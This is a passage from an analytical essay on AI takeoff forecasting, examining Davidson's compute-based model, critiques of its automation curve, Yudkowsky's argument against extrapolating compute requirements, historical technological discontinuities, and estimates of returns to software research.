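The critic found that this formula has an odd consequence. Suppose someone thinks the hardest tasks need a thousand times more computation than Davidson estimated, perhaps because they require large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error. Davidson notes in his report that AlphaStar, which learned the game StarCraft II partly in this way, needed about ten thousand times as much training computation as the language model GPT-1, though the two were about the same size. If this person still thinks language models will be enough for the first 20% of tasks, they raise T to 10^39 and G to 10^7, which keeps the 20% requirement at 10^32. The table shows the original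 curve before and after this change, and the critic's altered version after it.

| Share of tasks | Davidson's best guess | Davidson's curve, last tasks harder | Critic's curve, last tasks harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 | 10^36.7 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 | 10^31.1 |
| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 | 10^30.6 |
| Easiest tasks | 10^30 | 10^28.5 | 10^30 |

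On Davidson's curve, raising the requirement for automating the last tasks lowers it for the first ones. The requirement for 5% of tasks falls to about a twelfth. The requirement for 6%, the point at which investment surges, falls to about a tenth, so the surge arrives roughly two and a half years sooner. When the 20% requirement stays fixed, every tenfold increase in the gap between the 20% and 100% requirements divides the 5% requirement by about 2.3.

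The effect can even outweigh a change that raises the 20% requirement. Starting from Kokotajlo's estimates, the critic raised the full requirement from 3 × 10^29 to 10^33 and the gap from 10^2 to 10^5. Both 20% and 100% automation become harder, but by the formula the 5% requirement falls to less than a third of its earlier value, and investors still wake up earlier.

The critic's altered code sets the requirements for smaller shares of tasks as fixed fractions of the requirement for 20% of tasks: about 14% of it for a tenth of tasks, 3.7% for a twentieth and 1% for the easiest. It sets the requirement for 50% of tasks as a weighted average of the 20% and 100% requirements. These settings reproduce Davidson's best-guess curve almost exactly, so the two versions differ noticeably only when someone changes the inputs.

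The critic compared the two versions in two scenarios. In the first, shown in the table, the last tasks are a thousand times harder. Davidson's version reaches 20% automation earlier than before, and takeoff lasts about 8.6 years. In the altered version, the early milestones don't change, and takeoff lasts 11 years.

In the other story, 20% automation still needs about 10^32 FLOP, around ten million times as much as GPT-4's training, but a clever trick in how the AI reasons is then enough to automate everything else. The gap is about 1, as is every power of its seventh root, so on Davidson's curve even the easiest tasks need 10^32 FLOP. Investors wake up three years later, AGI arrives a little over a year earlier, and takeoff lasts just over nine months. In the altered version, investors wake up when they did before, AGI arrives 3.4 years earlier, and takeoff lasts about a tenth of a year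 longer than in Davidson's version.

Davidson, who commented on a draft of the criticism, defended linking the two ends of the curve because if tasks turn out to be bunched together above 20%, it is reasonable to expect them to be more bunched below it too. The critic's version can't represent this, because changing the gap doesn't affect the spacing of the early tasks. The critic accepted this drawback and offered the new code only to expose the assumption, without claiming it was better.

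Davidson's reason makes sense for someone who learns that tasks in general vary more in difficulty than they had thought, but not for someone who has learned something about only the hardest tasks. The curve is also inconsistent with Davidson's own expectations. In orders of magnitude, the distance from the easiest tasks to 20% is always half the distance from 20% to 100%, but he wrote that he expected the distance from 1% to 20% to be about as large as the latter, or larger. The critic suspects that he chose the formula partly for convenience.

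This structural assumption affects some results much more than others. Takeoff is about a quarter longer in one story and almost unchanged in the other, while the dates of early automation and AGI move by two or three years. Nostalgebraist's charge is too strong for this part of the model, because the hidden assumption changes the results but does not determine them.

### Slower takeoff and earlier AGI

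Davidson thought several lessons from his model would hold even for people who rejected its details. One was that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier.

This follows mathematically from the model's assumptions. If the full requirement stays at 10^36 and the gap rises from 10^4 to 10^7, the requirement for 20% of tasks falls from 10^32 to 10^29, and that for 5% falls from 10^30.6 to 10^26.5. No requirement rises. AI therefore starts helping with research sooner, investors increase spending sooner, and developers reach 10^36 sooner. AGI arrives somewhat earlier, but takeoff begins much earlier, so it lasts longer.

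The critic accepts that this is true of the model but doesn't think the same follows for the world. A user who changes the gap in the model keeps everything else fixed, but whatever makes takeoff slow in reality may change other things too. The critic argues that the claim holds for the world only if, for a given difficulty of AGI, the causes of a slower takeoff are independent of the causes of a later AGI, and that Davidson gives no argument that they are.

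The critic's counterexample is a world in which takeoff is slow because AI runs into practical obstacles after the first 20% of tasks. The same obstacles could make it harder for plentiful AI work on some research tasks to compensate for scarce human work on others. They could also make AI expensive to put to use, so that companies only want systems that are cheap to run. Developers would then be unable to make up for less training by using more computation when the AI runs, as Davidson's model allows.

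To represent this world, the critic kept the full requirement the same, raised the gap to 10^7, removed the trade-off between training and running costs, and lowered the parameter for how easily one kind of research labour substitutes for another from −0.5 to −1.25. With these settings, takeoff is slower and AGI arrives later.

The change in the substitution parameter is larger than it looks. In the simplest version of the equation, all research tasks are equally important and AI does a fraction f of them in unlimited quantity. Research output is then multiplied by

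(1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ is the substitution parameter. If AI does half the tasks, output rises eightfold when ρ is −0.5 but only about three and a half times when it is −1.25. If tasks can't substitute for each other at all, output only doubles, as in METR's model. Early automation gives less help to research in the critic's world, which can cancel the advantage of starting earlier.

The counterexample shows that the opposite relationship is possible, but it depends on values the critic picked to produce it. The critic's further claim, that the model gives no grounds for assigning the lesson even a modest probability, is too strong. The lesson would follow if gap size and bottlenecks were independent, but it doesn't require that. A larger gap brings AGI forward directly, while any bottlenecks that come with it push AGI back, and Davidson's lesson holds whenever the direct effect is larger.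 His model gives some evidence about the size of the direct effect but none about how often large gaps and bad bottlenecks occur together.

Davidson also concluded that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. While experimenting with the model, he had noticed that long takeoffs were difficult to produce without enormous training requirements. He also argued for the conclusion without the model. AI is already progressing very quickly and will probably speed up after automating 20% of tasks, so if getting from there to full automation takes more than ten years, full automation must be far harder than 20%. AI in 2023 brought in under $100 billion a year and probably couldn't automate even 1% of tasks, so 20% must itself be far off, and full automation would be very hard.

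If effective compute grows tenfold a year, for example, a ten-year takeoff requires AGI to need 10^10 times as much compute as AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks. With Davidson's estimate for the 20% level, that puts AGI at 10^42 FLOP.

The critic objected that if these premises come from the model, the argument is circular, and if they come from elsewhere, Davidson should say where. The charge of circularity seems unfair to Davidson's verbal argument, since anyone can assess how fast AI is progressing without running the simulation. The critic has a better objection, which is that the easy tasks might be simple to automate while later ones need high-quality data that nobody has. Companies might then be disappointed and cut their investment, and takeoff could be slow even though AGI needed no extraordinary amount of computation. Davidson's verbal argument assumes that ten years of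 extra effective compute would overcome obstacles like this one, and so does the model.

### Bridging premises

The critic's general complaint is that the report lacks bridging premises. These are claims about what each quantity in a model stands for, and reasons to think that the real quantities affect each other as the equations require. Most people who use simple models supply these premises without thinking about it. For example, they treat a situation as a prisoner's dilemma only after checking that it involves at least two parties who want different things and act more or less rationally.

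Davidson discusses at length how things he left out might bias his results towards a faster or slower takeoff. The critic thinks this is premature, and illustrates the point with an absurd model that predicts how many meals people will eat next week by multiplying their number of children by a random number up to 10,000. Its inventor might explain that the model will underestimate if people are hungrier than usual and overestimate if they are poorer, but this doesn't matter until somebody gives a reason to think the formula is related to how many meals people eat.

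The comparison is much too harsh on Davidson's model, as the critic acknowledges. The bridging premises are reasonably good for some parts of the model and mostly missing for others. Researchers can check the link between research effort and better software against decades of data. No comparable evidence supports the assumptions that cognitive tasks fall in a single order according to the computation needed to train an AI to do them, or that workers whose tasks are automated move to other tasks at once.

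Takeoff models are weakest when people reinterpret a parameter to cover something the model omits. Davidson's equations describe the automation of tasks that existed when he wrote, but automation may create new tasks that AI can't do. To account for these, he suggested lowering the substitution parameter and including any new tasks in the requirement for AGI. A critic points out that the requirement then depends on when AGI arrives, because a longer takeoff leaves more time for new tasks to appear. Users would therefore have to forecast takeoff before they could set one of the inputs the model uses to forecast it.

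Yudkowsky used Lucas's argument about inflation against people who extrapolate trends from an era when humans did all the research. The critic applies a stronger form of that argument to Davidson's model, saying its equations would have to stay accurate both when circumstances changed and when users changed what its quantities meant. The critic thinks this is harder to check in a complicated model than in a simple one, and would rather not use Davidson's model at all for a future with many new tasks.

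Davidson also pointed out to the critic that many people have never thought through in detail how takeoff might go, and that the model could give them a first detailed picture. The critic thought this made things worse, since people without a picture of their own are the least likely to notice an assumption they would reject. The critic was partly worried about the influence of long reports from a major funder. People may anchor on the headline numbers and start to express their disagreements in the report's vocabulary, even when they really object to how the report divides up the problem.

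### When a deduction teaches something

A model's conclusions are already contained in its assumptions, just as the theorems of geometry are contained in the axioms. People still learn from geometry because they can accept the axioms without seeing what follows from them. They can learn from a takeoff model in the same way, provided they have reasons to accept its assumptions that don't depend on liking the result.

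In a 1966 paper, the ecologist Richard Levins advised scientists whose available models are all unrealistic to build several that simplify the world in different ways and to trust the results they all share. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". In 1993 the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober replied that agreement guarantees a result only if at least one of the models is true. If they are all false, or nobody knows whether any is true, the models may agree only because they share a mistake.

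Takeoff models share many assumptions. The toy model and the AI Futures Model use versions of the same condition for accelerating progress, so finding it in both is no more evidence than finding it in one. Davidson took his training requirement from Cotra's report. In all these models, including METR's simpler one, progress depends smoothly on effort and computing power.

The critic's altered code is a small example of the problem. If only the gap rises, every requirement below 100% falls in the altered version too, so a slower takeoff still brings AGI forward. In Levins's terms, the result is robust to a change in the automation curve. But both versions assume that the gap can rise without any accompanying bottlenecks, and the critic disputes that assumption. Testing it would require a model that drops it.

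The economist Robert Sugden offered a more forgiving account of unrealistic models in his 2000 paper *Credible Worlds*. He thought of a model as an imaginary world, from which people draw conclusions about the real one much as they might draw conclusions about one city from another. One of his examples was Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Schelling put two kinds of coin on a chequerboard and moved any coin if fewer than about a third of its neighbours were of its own kind. Even with this low threshold, the board became sharply segregated. Schelling didn't show that any American city had become segregated this way, but Sugden thought people could still learn from the model because its world is believable, given what they know about how people choose where to live.

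Davidson's lesson about slower takeoff resembles Schelling's result. Many people would have guessed that slow progress after the first 20% of tasks meant a later AGI. The model showed otherwise, and anyone can now explain why without it. Weaker AI that arrives earlier has more time to help with research and attract investment. People can check that reason against what they know about AI and add the critic's bottlenecks where they think they belong.

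Davidson's median takeoff of about three years comes from many numbers combined through equations that include the automation curve, and the model offers no other support for it to someone who distrusts those equations. Cotra's forecast has a similar limitation. Its finding that growth rates matter more than biology is easy to check by hand, but its date is only as reliable as the growth rates.

Some participants in the debate have concluded that forecasters would now gain little by refining parameter ranges, because the shared assumptions largely determine the result. They would prefer tests of whether AI could keep improving its own software without more computers, whether it could greatly expand chip production, and whether computing will keep getting cheaper.

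## The case that decisive insights cannot be extrapolated

All these models treat new ideas as improvements in software that multiply the value of computing power by a smoothly growing factor. None of those tests would check this assumption. Yudkowsky attacked it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imaginary dialogue in which he argues with earlier forecasters and then with Open Philanthropy about Cotra's report. Unless AGI comes very soon, he expects it to come from methods that nobody has invented yet. If he is right, the computation AGI would need under today's methods is a poor guide to how much it will need or when it will arrive.

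### Moravec's forecast

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated from the workings of the retina that a human brain performs about 10^13 operations per second. He extended the trend in computing power to predict that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and expected human-level AI at about the same time. Even if two of his figures were ten times too low, the date would be only about seven years later.

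Yudkowsky gives him credit for the hardware, which he says arrived in 2008. In fact Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 operations per second in 2002, so the computers were early, and human-level AI still didn't follow. Yudkowsky's explanation is that the date depends on three things, of which Moravec had estimated one:

C(t) ≥ T(K(t))

C is the computing power available in year t, K is what researchers know about building AI, and T is the computing power they need, given that knowledge. AGI becomes possible when C reaches T. Moravec had a good graph of C, but nobody has a graph of K, and almost nothing is known about T. He used the speed of a brain instead. Yudkowsky's argument against doing this, or anything like it, has five steps:

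1. The computing power needed to build AGI depends on how much its builders know.
2. Knowledge accumulates, so the requirement falls over time.
3. Some discoveries change what AI does with computation, as well as how much it needs.
4. People can often foresee that a discovery will come, but rarely when.
5. An estimate based on today's methods therefore gives neither the requirement that will matter nor the date when computers will meet it.

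The history of AI is good evidence that methods change in this way. In 1988 a chess program searched through possible moves and programmers adjusted it by hand, so Moravec had no reason to count the computation used in training, which is now vastly more than a model uses to produce a single answer. As late as 2007, the winning entry in Netflix's contest to predict film ratings averaged 107 models. A modern engineer would train one larger model, but nobody then had a standard way to turn much more computing power into much better results.

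Yudkowsky illustrates the claim about dates with powered flight and nuclear weapons. People predicted both, but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. Some expected them decades too early, and others decades too late. Wilbur Wright later admitted telling his brother in 1901, two years before their first powered flight, that people would not fly for fifty years. Similarly, Yudkowsky says, it is much easier to know that a serious pandemic will happen eventually than to know that one will start in November 2019.

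The atomic bomb is a weaker example of an unpredictable invention than it looks. In July 1941 a British committee of physicists reported that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. That was about a year and a half too early, which is a good forecast for an invention without precedent. The committee already knew how a bomb would work and roughly how much uranium it needed. The argument is therefore strongest when nobody knows the route to an invention, and the dispute about AI depends on whether today's methods are already the route to advanced AI.

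### Software as a multiplier

Cotra's report, Davidson's model and the toy model all replace the unknown T(K(t)) with a requirement under present methods, divided by a number that grows as software improves. Cotra assumed that the requirement halves every two to three years.

Yudkowsky tested the assumption that the computation needed to match a given AI halves every few years by applying it to the past. Fifteen years of such halvings make software about fifty times more efficient, so researchers using the methods of 2006 should have been able to match any AI of 2021 with fifty times its computation. By the same reasoning, they could have built a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computation that AlphaGo used. He thought this was plainly false, because in 2006 researchers were only starting to learn how to train networks with more than a few layers.

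In the dialogue, Open Philanthropy denies that its model implies this, and Yudkowsky leaves its explanation blank because he can't predict it. One possible answer is that Cotra's claim covers only today's methods and later ones. She assumed that today's methods would work with an enormous amount of computation, and that later methods would need less. Her claim doesn't require the methods of 2006 to have been capable of everything that came later, but it does require today's methods to be capable of AGI with enough computation, and Yudkowsky rejects that assumption.

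Yudkowsky also thinks it is a mistake to compare amounts of computation across systems as different as brains and computers. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently brains and chips use energy. He argues that comparing computation would seem equally absurd to them if they knew as much about how brains and chips use it.

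Karnofsky replied that he would take a forecast based on power consumption seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power, if insect-like abilities had appeared at insect-like levels of power use, and if there were no better measure. He thinks all of this is roughly true of computation. This seems a fair answer to the analogy, although a steady relationship within one family of methods may not hold for the next.

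### An upper bound on the date

Karnofsky's main reply was his earlier defence that Cotra's report sets a limit on how late transformative AI will arrive. He added that the report never assumed AI developers would stick to today's methods. Cotra reasoned that by the time a developer can afford one expensive route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one, so new ideas can only bring the date forward. She expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI around 2025, because data or safety testing might hold it back. For dates like 2075, she expected the model to understate the chance, because researchers would probably have found a completely different path by then.

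Karnofsky's description of the report as a bound answers the charge that Cotra ignored new methods, but not every use of the report fits that description. Cotra also wrote that her probabilities were most reasonably read as a rough central estimate. She thought the delays she had left out might cancel the effect of methods that need less compute. Anyone who uses her median as a best guess relies on this judgement, and treating the report as a bound doesn't support the judgement.

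In his dialogue, Yudkowsky had already considered whether the calculation could be a "soft upper bound", a level of computation that would probably be enough. He answered that this assumes the high-compute route works. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size Cotra estimated for a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

Yudkowsky's imaginary opponent then points out an inconsistency. If the route might not work at all, the estimate isn't an upper bound, but then he can't also say that it is predictably too high. Yudkowsky partly concedes this. He says that the biological estimate gives very little information about the date, and that, separately, his own view of AI makes him think Cotra's dates are too late.

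Karnofsky thought it probable that something not too different from GPT would work, given enough computation and decades of further innovation. The evidence so far supports him, since language models have gone far beyond GPT-3, though with training methods that GPT-3 lacked. He also doubted that a new paradigm would necessarily dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suggested that the field had changed paradigms more often in the past because earlier ones were making less progress.

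Yudkowsky and Karnofsky also drew opposite lessons from Moravec. Yudkowsky cited "Platt's law", a joke that forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away, and noted that Cotra's median was also thirty years away. Karnofsky replied that people using her analysis had reached medians ranging from 15 years or less to his own 40. He also found Moravec's forecast impressive, because most people in 1988 would have said that human-level AI was nowhere in sight, and if it arrives by the middle of this century, Moravec was closer than they were. That is a reason to prefer Moravec to people who ignored the question, but it isn't evidence that brain speed was the right quantity to use.

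### Tested abstractions and deeper causes

An older version of this dispute was about which ideas to use when thinking about an unprecedented event. In *Friendliness Factors* (2008) and the blog posts that followed it, Hanson debated with Yudkowsky whether a single AI could suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

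Yudkowsky distinguished three kinds of problem. Engineers could calculate the path of the first moon rocket because they could predict each part precisely. People planning an ordinary project do better to look at how long similar projects took. For something new, where the causes change, he thought neither method works and people can reach only loose conclusions about the direction of change. He would say that progress should speed up when minds running a million times faster replace human engineers, but not that its doubling time should halve.

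He objected to extending Moore's law past that point because human thought had produced the trend, an early version of the point he later made with Lucas's argument about inflation. *Whence Your Abstractions?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses Socrates and the hemlock to illustrate the difference between a pattern and its cause. Someone can predict that Socrates will die because others who drank hemlock died, but someone who knows how the poison acts on nerves and muscles can predict it without having seen a case.

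Hanson denied that one of these ways of thinking is deep and the other shallow, because each simplification suits a purpose. People need to know a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its texture and colour to decide whether it would look good on a wall. He therefore wanted new simplifications tested on familiar subjects first. Economists had spent decades testing their ideas about growth on real economies, while Yudkowsky had developed his idea of "optimization" largely by himself. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, Hanson called this his main criticism of discussions of AI risk.

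Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have predicted human intelligence using only ideas tested before humans existed. Hanson conceded that some possible observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job, which means that his rule of relying on tested ideas would sometimes miss the largest events. But this doesn't help anyone choose among untested ideas, and Hanson worried that there are far too many of them. He was also unsure of his own trend, and gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the historical pattern of growth would not continue roughly as before.

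Today's takeoff models combine both approaches. Their equations for research effort and diminishing returns come largely from the economics that Hanson trusted. The models apply these equations to a world in which AI does the research, where Yudkowsky expected old trends to fail.

Yudkowsky was consistent about predicting dates, although he called for formal curves in 2013 and dismissed Cotra's calculation in 2021. In 2008 he had already written that no mathematics could predict the course of a fast takeoff quantitatively, because real events would include "discrete jumps, bottlenecks, bonanzas, insights", and an AI improving itself would amplify even small irregularities. In 2013 he wanted equations to settle questions of direction rather than to predict dates. His chess equation already separated computing power from programmers' work, much as his later account of AGI separates computing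 power from knowledge.

In 2013 Yudkowsky used human evolution and the history of chess programs to argue about the returns to improving intelligence. This is in tension with the claim that a decisive insight can make past trends irrelevant, since such an insight could also change those returns. The most plausible way to reconcile the two positions is that the average result of many discoveries is easier to predict than the date or size of any one of them. Defenders of smooth models can say the same, so the two sides are left disagreeing about how much of the remaining progress depends on a few discoveries.

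### Putting a jump into a model

A modeller who takes Yudkowsky's argument seriously can include a probability of breakthroughs in the model. If each simulated year has a 5% chance of a discovery that cuts the computation AGI requires by a factor of 100, about 40% of simulations will contain at least one such discovery within ten years. Each discovery brings AGI forward by two years if effective compute is growing tenfold a year, and by about four if it is growing threefold. The spread of dates across thousands of simulations will still look smooth, so a smooth-looking forecast can come from a model that includes jumps.

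Someone has to choose the 5% and the hundredfold cut, and Yudkowsky says nobody knows either number. He allows people to put a probability distribution on their ignorance if they can't find anything better, as long as they don't mistake it for knowledge. A constant chance is also wrong for takeoff. If AI speeds up research, discoveries should come faster, so the probability has to rise with research effort.

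The timing of a jump matters much more once AI does the research. In the toy model with r equal to 1, software doubles every month, so a thousandfold gain takes ten months. If a discovery after five months makes the software eight times better, two doublings remain. These would take two more months if humans were doing the research at the old pace. But eight times as many AI researchers are now at work, so each doubling takes an eighth of a month, and the takeoff ends about a week after the discovery. Adding one term to the model is enough to capture this amplification, which Yudkowsky had in mind in 2008.

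Another way to represent a sudden change is to set Davidson's effective FLOP gap close to 1, as in the critic's story about a reasoning trick. This makes takeoff abrupt, but the jump still happens at a fixed amount of computation, so the model predicts its date from the growth of computing power. The model therefore can't represent an idea that arrives earlier or later than that growth implies.

A step increase in algorithmic efficiency is more like a discovery. The modeller multiplies software efficiency by some factor in a particular year, so the same computers can do more. An outside reviewer of Davidson's report doubted that this captures the most important advances. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer praises the attempt as a baseline to criticise but compares it to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft.

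The reviewer's main example is chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Researchers usually measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less computation it takes to train a model to a fixed score. Chain of thought leaves the training unchanged and has the same model produce a different kind of text. The reviewer considers this a qualitative change, like a person moving from a quick reaction to deliberate thought. The reviewer would not be shocked if another such trick led to full automation within a few years.

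The gain from having a model write out its steps can sometimes be converted into a multiplier by estimating how much more training the model would need to do as well without them. But this doesn't help if no affordable amount of training would be enough. Part of the gain comes from using more computation while the AI runs. Davidson's model can trade this against training, but the option was off by default in the version the reviewer read. The reviewer wanted it on, and estimated that the extra computation could substitute for up to about a thousandfold increase in training computation.

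The reviewer also argued that new designs may do more than multiply the value of computation by a constant. Droppo and Elibol (2021) had measured how the errors of two kinds of neural network fall as training computation grows. The older kind, the LSTM, improved more slowly than the transformer, the design behind current language models, and the two were equal at about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP. By the reviewer's formula, an LSTM needs this much computation to match a transformer trained with C:

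C₀ × (C / C₀)^1.18

where C₀ is the point at which they are equal. At 10^24 FLOP, the transformer is worth about ten times its computation in LSTM terms. At 10^36, Davidson's best guess for AGI, it is worth about 1,400 times. A modeller who measured the advantage at 10^24 and treated it as fixed would be too low by a factor of nearly 150, and three such changes of design would make the error several million.

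These numbers come from extending a small difference between two fitted curves twelve powers of ten beyond the reviewer's starting point, so they are far too uncertain to use directly. The structural point is stronger, because multiplying hardware by software is an assumption, and under it no value of the software parameter makes an idea more valuable on larger computers.

The reviewer thought these missing tricks could well make takeoff sooner and faster than Davidson's model predicts. If no such trick arrives, they expected takeoff to be slower than in the model, because Davidson had probably set the FLOP gap too low. Averaging the two possibilities would summarise this view poorly, because someone who holds it thinks the middle of the range is the least likely outcome.

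### How often technologies jump

Historical records might at least help estimate how likely a jump is. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) looked for technologies that had suddenly moved far ahead of their trend. Its researchers collected suggestions, found historical data and compared each new record with what the earlier trend predicted. For example, if a measure stood at 600, had been growing by 2 a year, and reached 800 five years later, they counted a discontinuity of 95 years, because it had made 100 years of progress in five.

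They called a jump substantial if it was at least ten years ahead of the trend and large if it was at least a hundred. They called it robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out. The table gives the results for 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge lengths to book prices.

| Kind of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 88 | 20 |
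| Large | 39 | 15 |
| Large and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 large and robust discontinuities, some of them affecting more than one trend. These jumps made up about 14% of the progress in an average trend. Grace (2020), one of the researchers, wrote that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

The AI Impacts researchers chose trends they thought might contain jumps, so they treat their rates as a loose upper limit. *A prior for technological discontinuities* uses a broader list of 50 technologies and classifies 12 as having had big discontinuities. Its author guessed that a third of these would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%, compared with 32% of the trends in the AI Impacts study. The author thought even 8% might be too high.

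The probability these figures imply for AI depends on whether discontinuities are counted per year or per record. An average trend had about 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, which gives roughly a 3% chance of one over thirty years. But about 1.4% of new records were discontinuities of this kind, which gives a chance of about a third if an AI measure sets thirty records. AI sets records far more often than bridges do, and the historical data don't show whether jumps depend on the passage of time or on the number of attempts.

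The study covers both of Yudkowsky's examples. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but there is no clear evidence that they were a cheaper way to make explosions. The study found no large jump in flight speed between 1903 and 1976. But the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was a large jump in the speed of crossing the ocean, because aeroplanes had been getting faster for years and only then gained enough range.

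Grace points out that people could have predicted a similar jump in 1957, when intercontinental missiles suddenly became the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic. A missile without power for most of its flight has to travel extremely fast to go that far, so anyone who followed the steady growth in rockets' range could have foreseen the jump that would come when rockets could cross the ocean. Some discontinuities are smooth progress on one measure that appears abruptly on another, and a model that tracks the right quantity can forecast them. Nuclear weapons, however, depended on a discovery in physics, which a trend in explosives could not have revealed.

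Trends in individual product features, such as the size of a ship, also had more discontinuities, with an average of 4.6 per trend against 0.7 for all other trends. By analogy, a jump in one AI test score is more likely than a jump in the share of paid work that AI can do, which is closer to what Davidson's model tracks. Grace also found that in 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one change came with a discontinuity. A modeller who adds a single jump and then returns to the old growth rate may therefore miss the more important effect, the change in growth rate.

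AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, written when the group had verified only about five jumps, put the default chance of a jump at AGI quite low. It found the arguments that AGI is an exception unconvincing, though not decisively so. The AI cases in the group's study were smooth. The rating of the best chess program had no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018.

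AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that convinced much of the field to adopt deep learning, also did not break the earlier trend, although researchers had only two years of previous contest results to compare it with. Yudkowsky considered deep learning one of the decisive changes of method, yet it barely affected the trend in those results. Smooth progress on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that no decisive insight has occurred. The example is also somewhat reassuring for modellers, because it suggests that a trend can continue through such an insight.

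## How far parameters that are hard to measure move the answer

Even if no sudden insight breaks the trend, a smooth model can be wrong because modellers know some of its most important parameters only roughly. A small error in r, the returns to software research, can put the estimate above 1 when the true value is below it, or the reverse.

In the toy model, if r is 1.2, each doubling of software takes about 89% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take about nine times as long as the first. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before, and the total time grows without limit. The table compares the two cases, assuming that the first doubling takes a month.

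| Gain in software | Time if r = 1.2 | Time if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Eightfold | 2.7 months | 3.6 months |
| Thousandfold | 6 months | 25 months |
| Millionfold | 8 months | 14 years |
| Billionfold | 9 months | 79 years |

A poor estimate of r is good enough for predicting the first few months after full automation, but useless for predicting whether AI would quickly go far beyond human ability on existing computers.

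### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, r was 1.5.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers test every proposed change and record how much it adds to playing strength. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converts each gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measures effort by the number of tests. It estimates r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Because 1 is only a little more than one standard error away, the estimate suggests slowing progress but doesn't rule out acceleration.

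In four other fields, the researchers knew only the average rate of improvement over several years, so they had one observation per field. They measured effort by counting the authors who published on the subject. All four median estimates were above 1, but none was significantly above it, and Epoch AI gave them less weight than the chess result.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) extended the method to language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. They then tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's spending on computing and the size of its staff from 2022 to 2025. Software efficiency was growing about threefold a year, OpenAI's spending on computing almost fourfold and its staff a little over twofold. If computing counts for two thirds of research effort, these rates give an r of just under 1.

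| Field | Measure of effort | Central estimate of r | Does the range exclude 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | No |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | No |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | No |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 3.5 | No |
| Language models | Papers | 1.9 | Barely (1.07 to 3.21) |
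| Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | No range given |

The choice of what to count as effort halves the estimates for language models, which matter most for AI. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Counting OpenAI's resources misses what its researchers learned from universities. Universities have probably grown more slowly than AI companies, so including them would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r.

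Forethought's first report on the question used many of the same data but adjusted them by judgement, allowing up to a doubling of r for improvements made after a model's main training run and perhaps another doubling for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. This gave a best guess of about 1 to 4, which the report cut to 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing quickly. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* puts r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

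That 60% follows almost entirely from the range chosen for r. If r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.4 and 3.6 on a logarithmic scale, the median is 1.2 and the chance that r exceeds 1 is 58%. *GATE* uses 1.25 by default and allows for about a tenfold uncertainty in the parameter behind that figure. A tenfold range centred on 1.25 would run from about 0.4 to 4.

### What a good estimate of r would leave open

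Even a precise value of r wouldn't determine the speed of a takeoff. In the usual equation for research, the exponent λ measures how much faster ideas arrive when more researchers work at once, and the exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their ratio, r, determines whether progress accelerates, but how sharply it accelerates depends on their difference.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, averaged Ho and Whitfill's figures for three fields and got a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, research would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

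A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. They think the data can't separate the two exponents, but hope that their ratio is more reliable. With the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months if λ is 1, and about 44 months if λ is 0.5 because researchers often duplicate each other's work.

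Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the true r could differ from the estimates. Some software ideas, including the transformer, help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so part of the measured progress may have come from growing computing power. In that case, r would be lower once computing power stopped growing. But it may also be that no number of mediocre researchers can replace one brilliant one, in which case improving the AI would add more than the equations allow.

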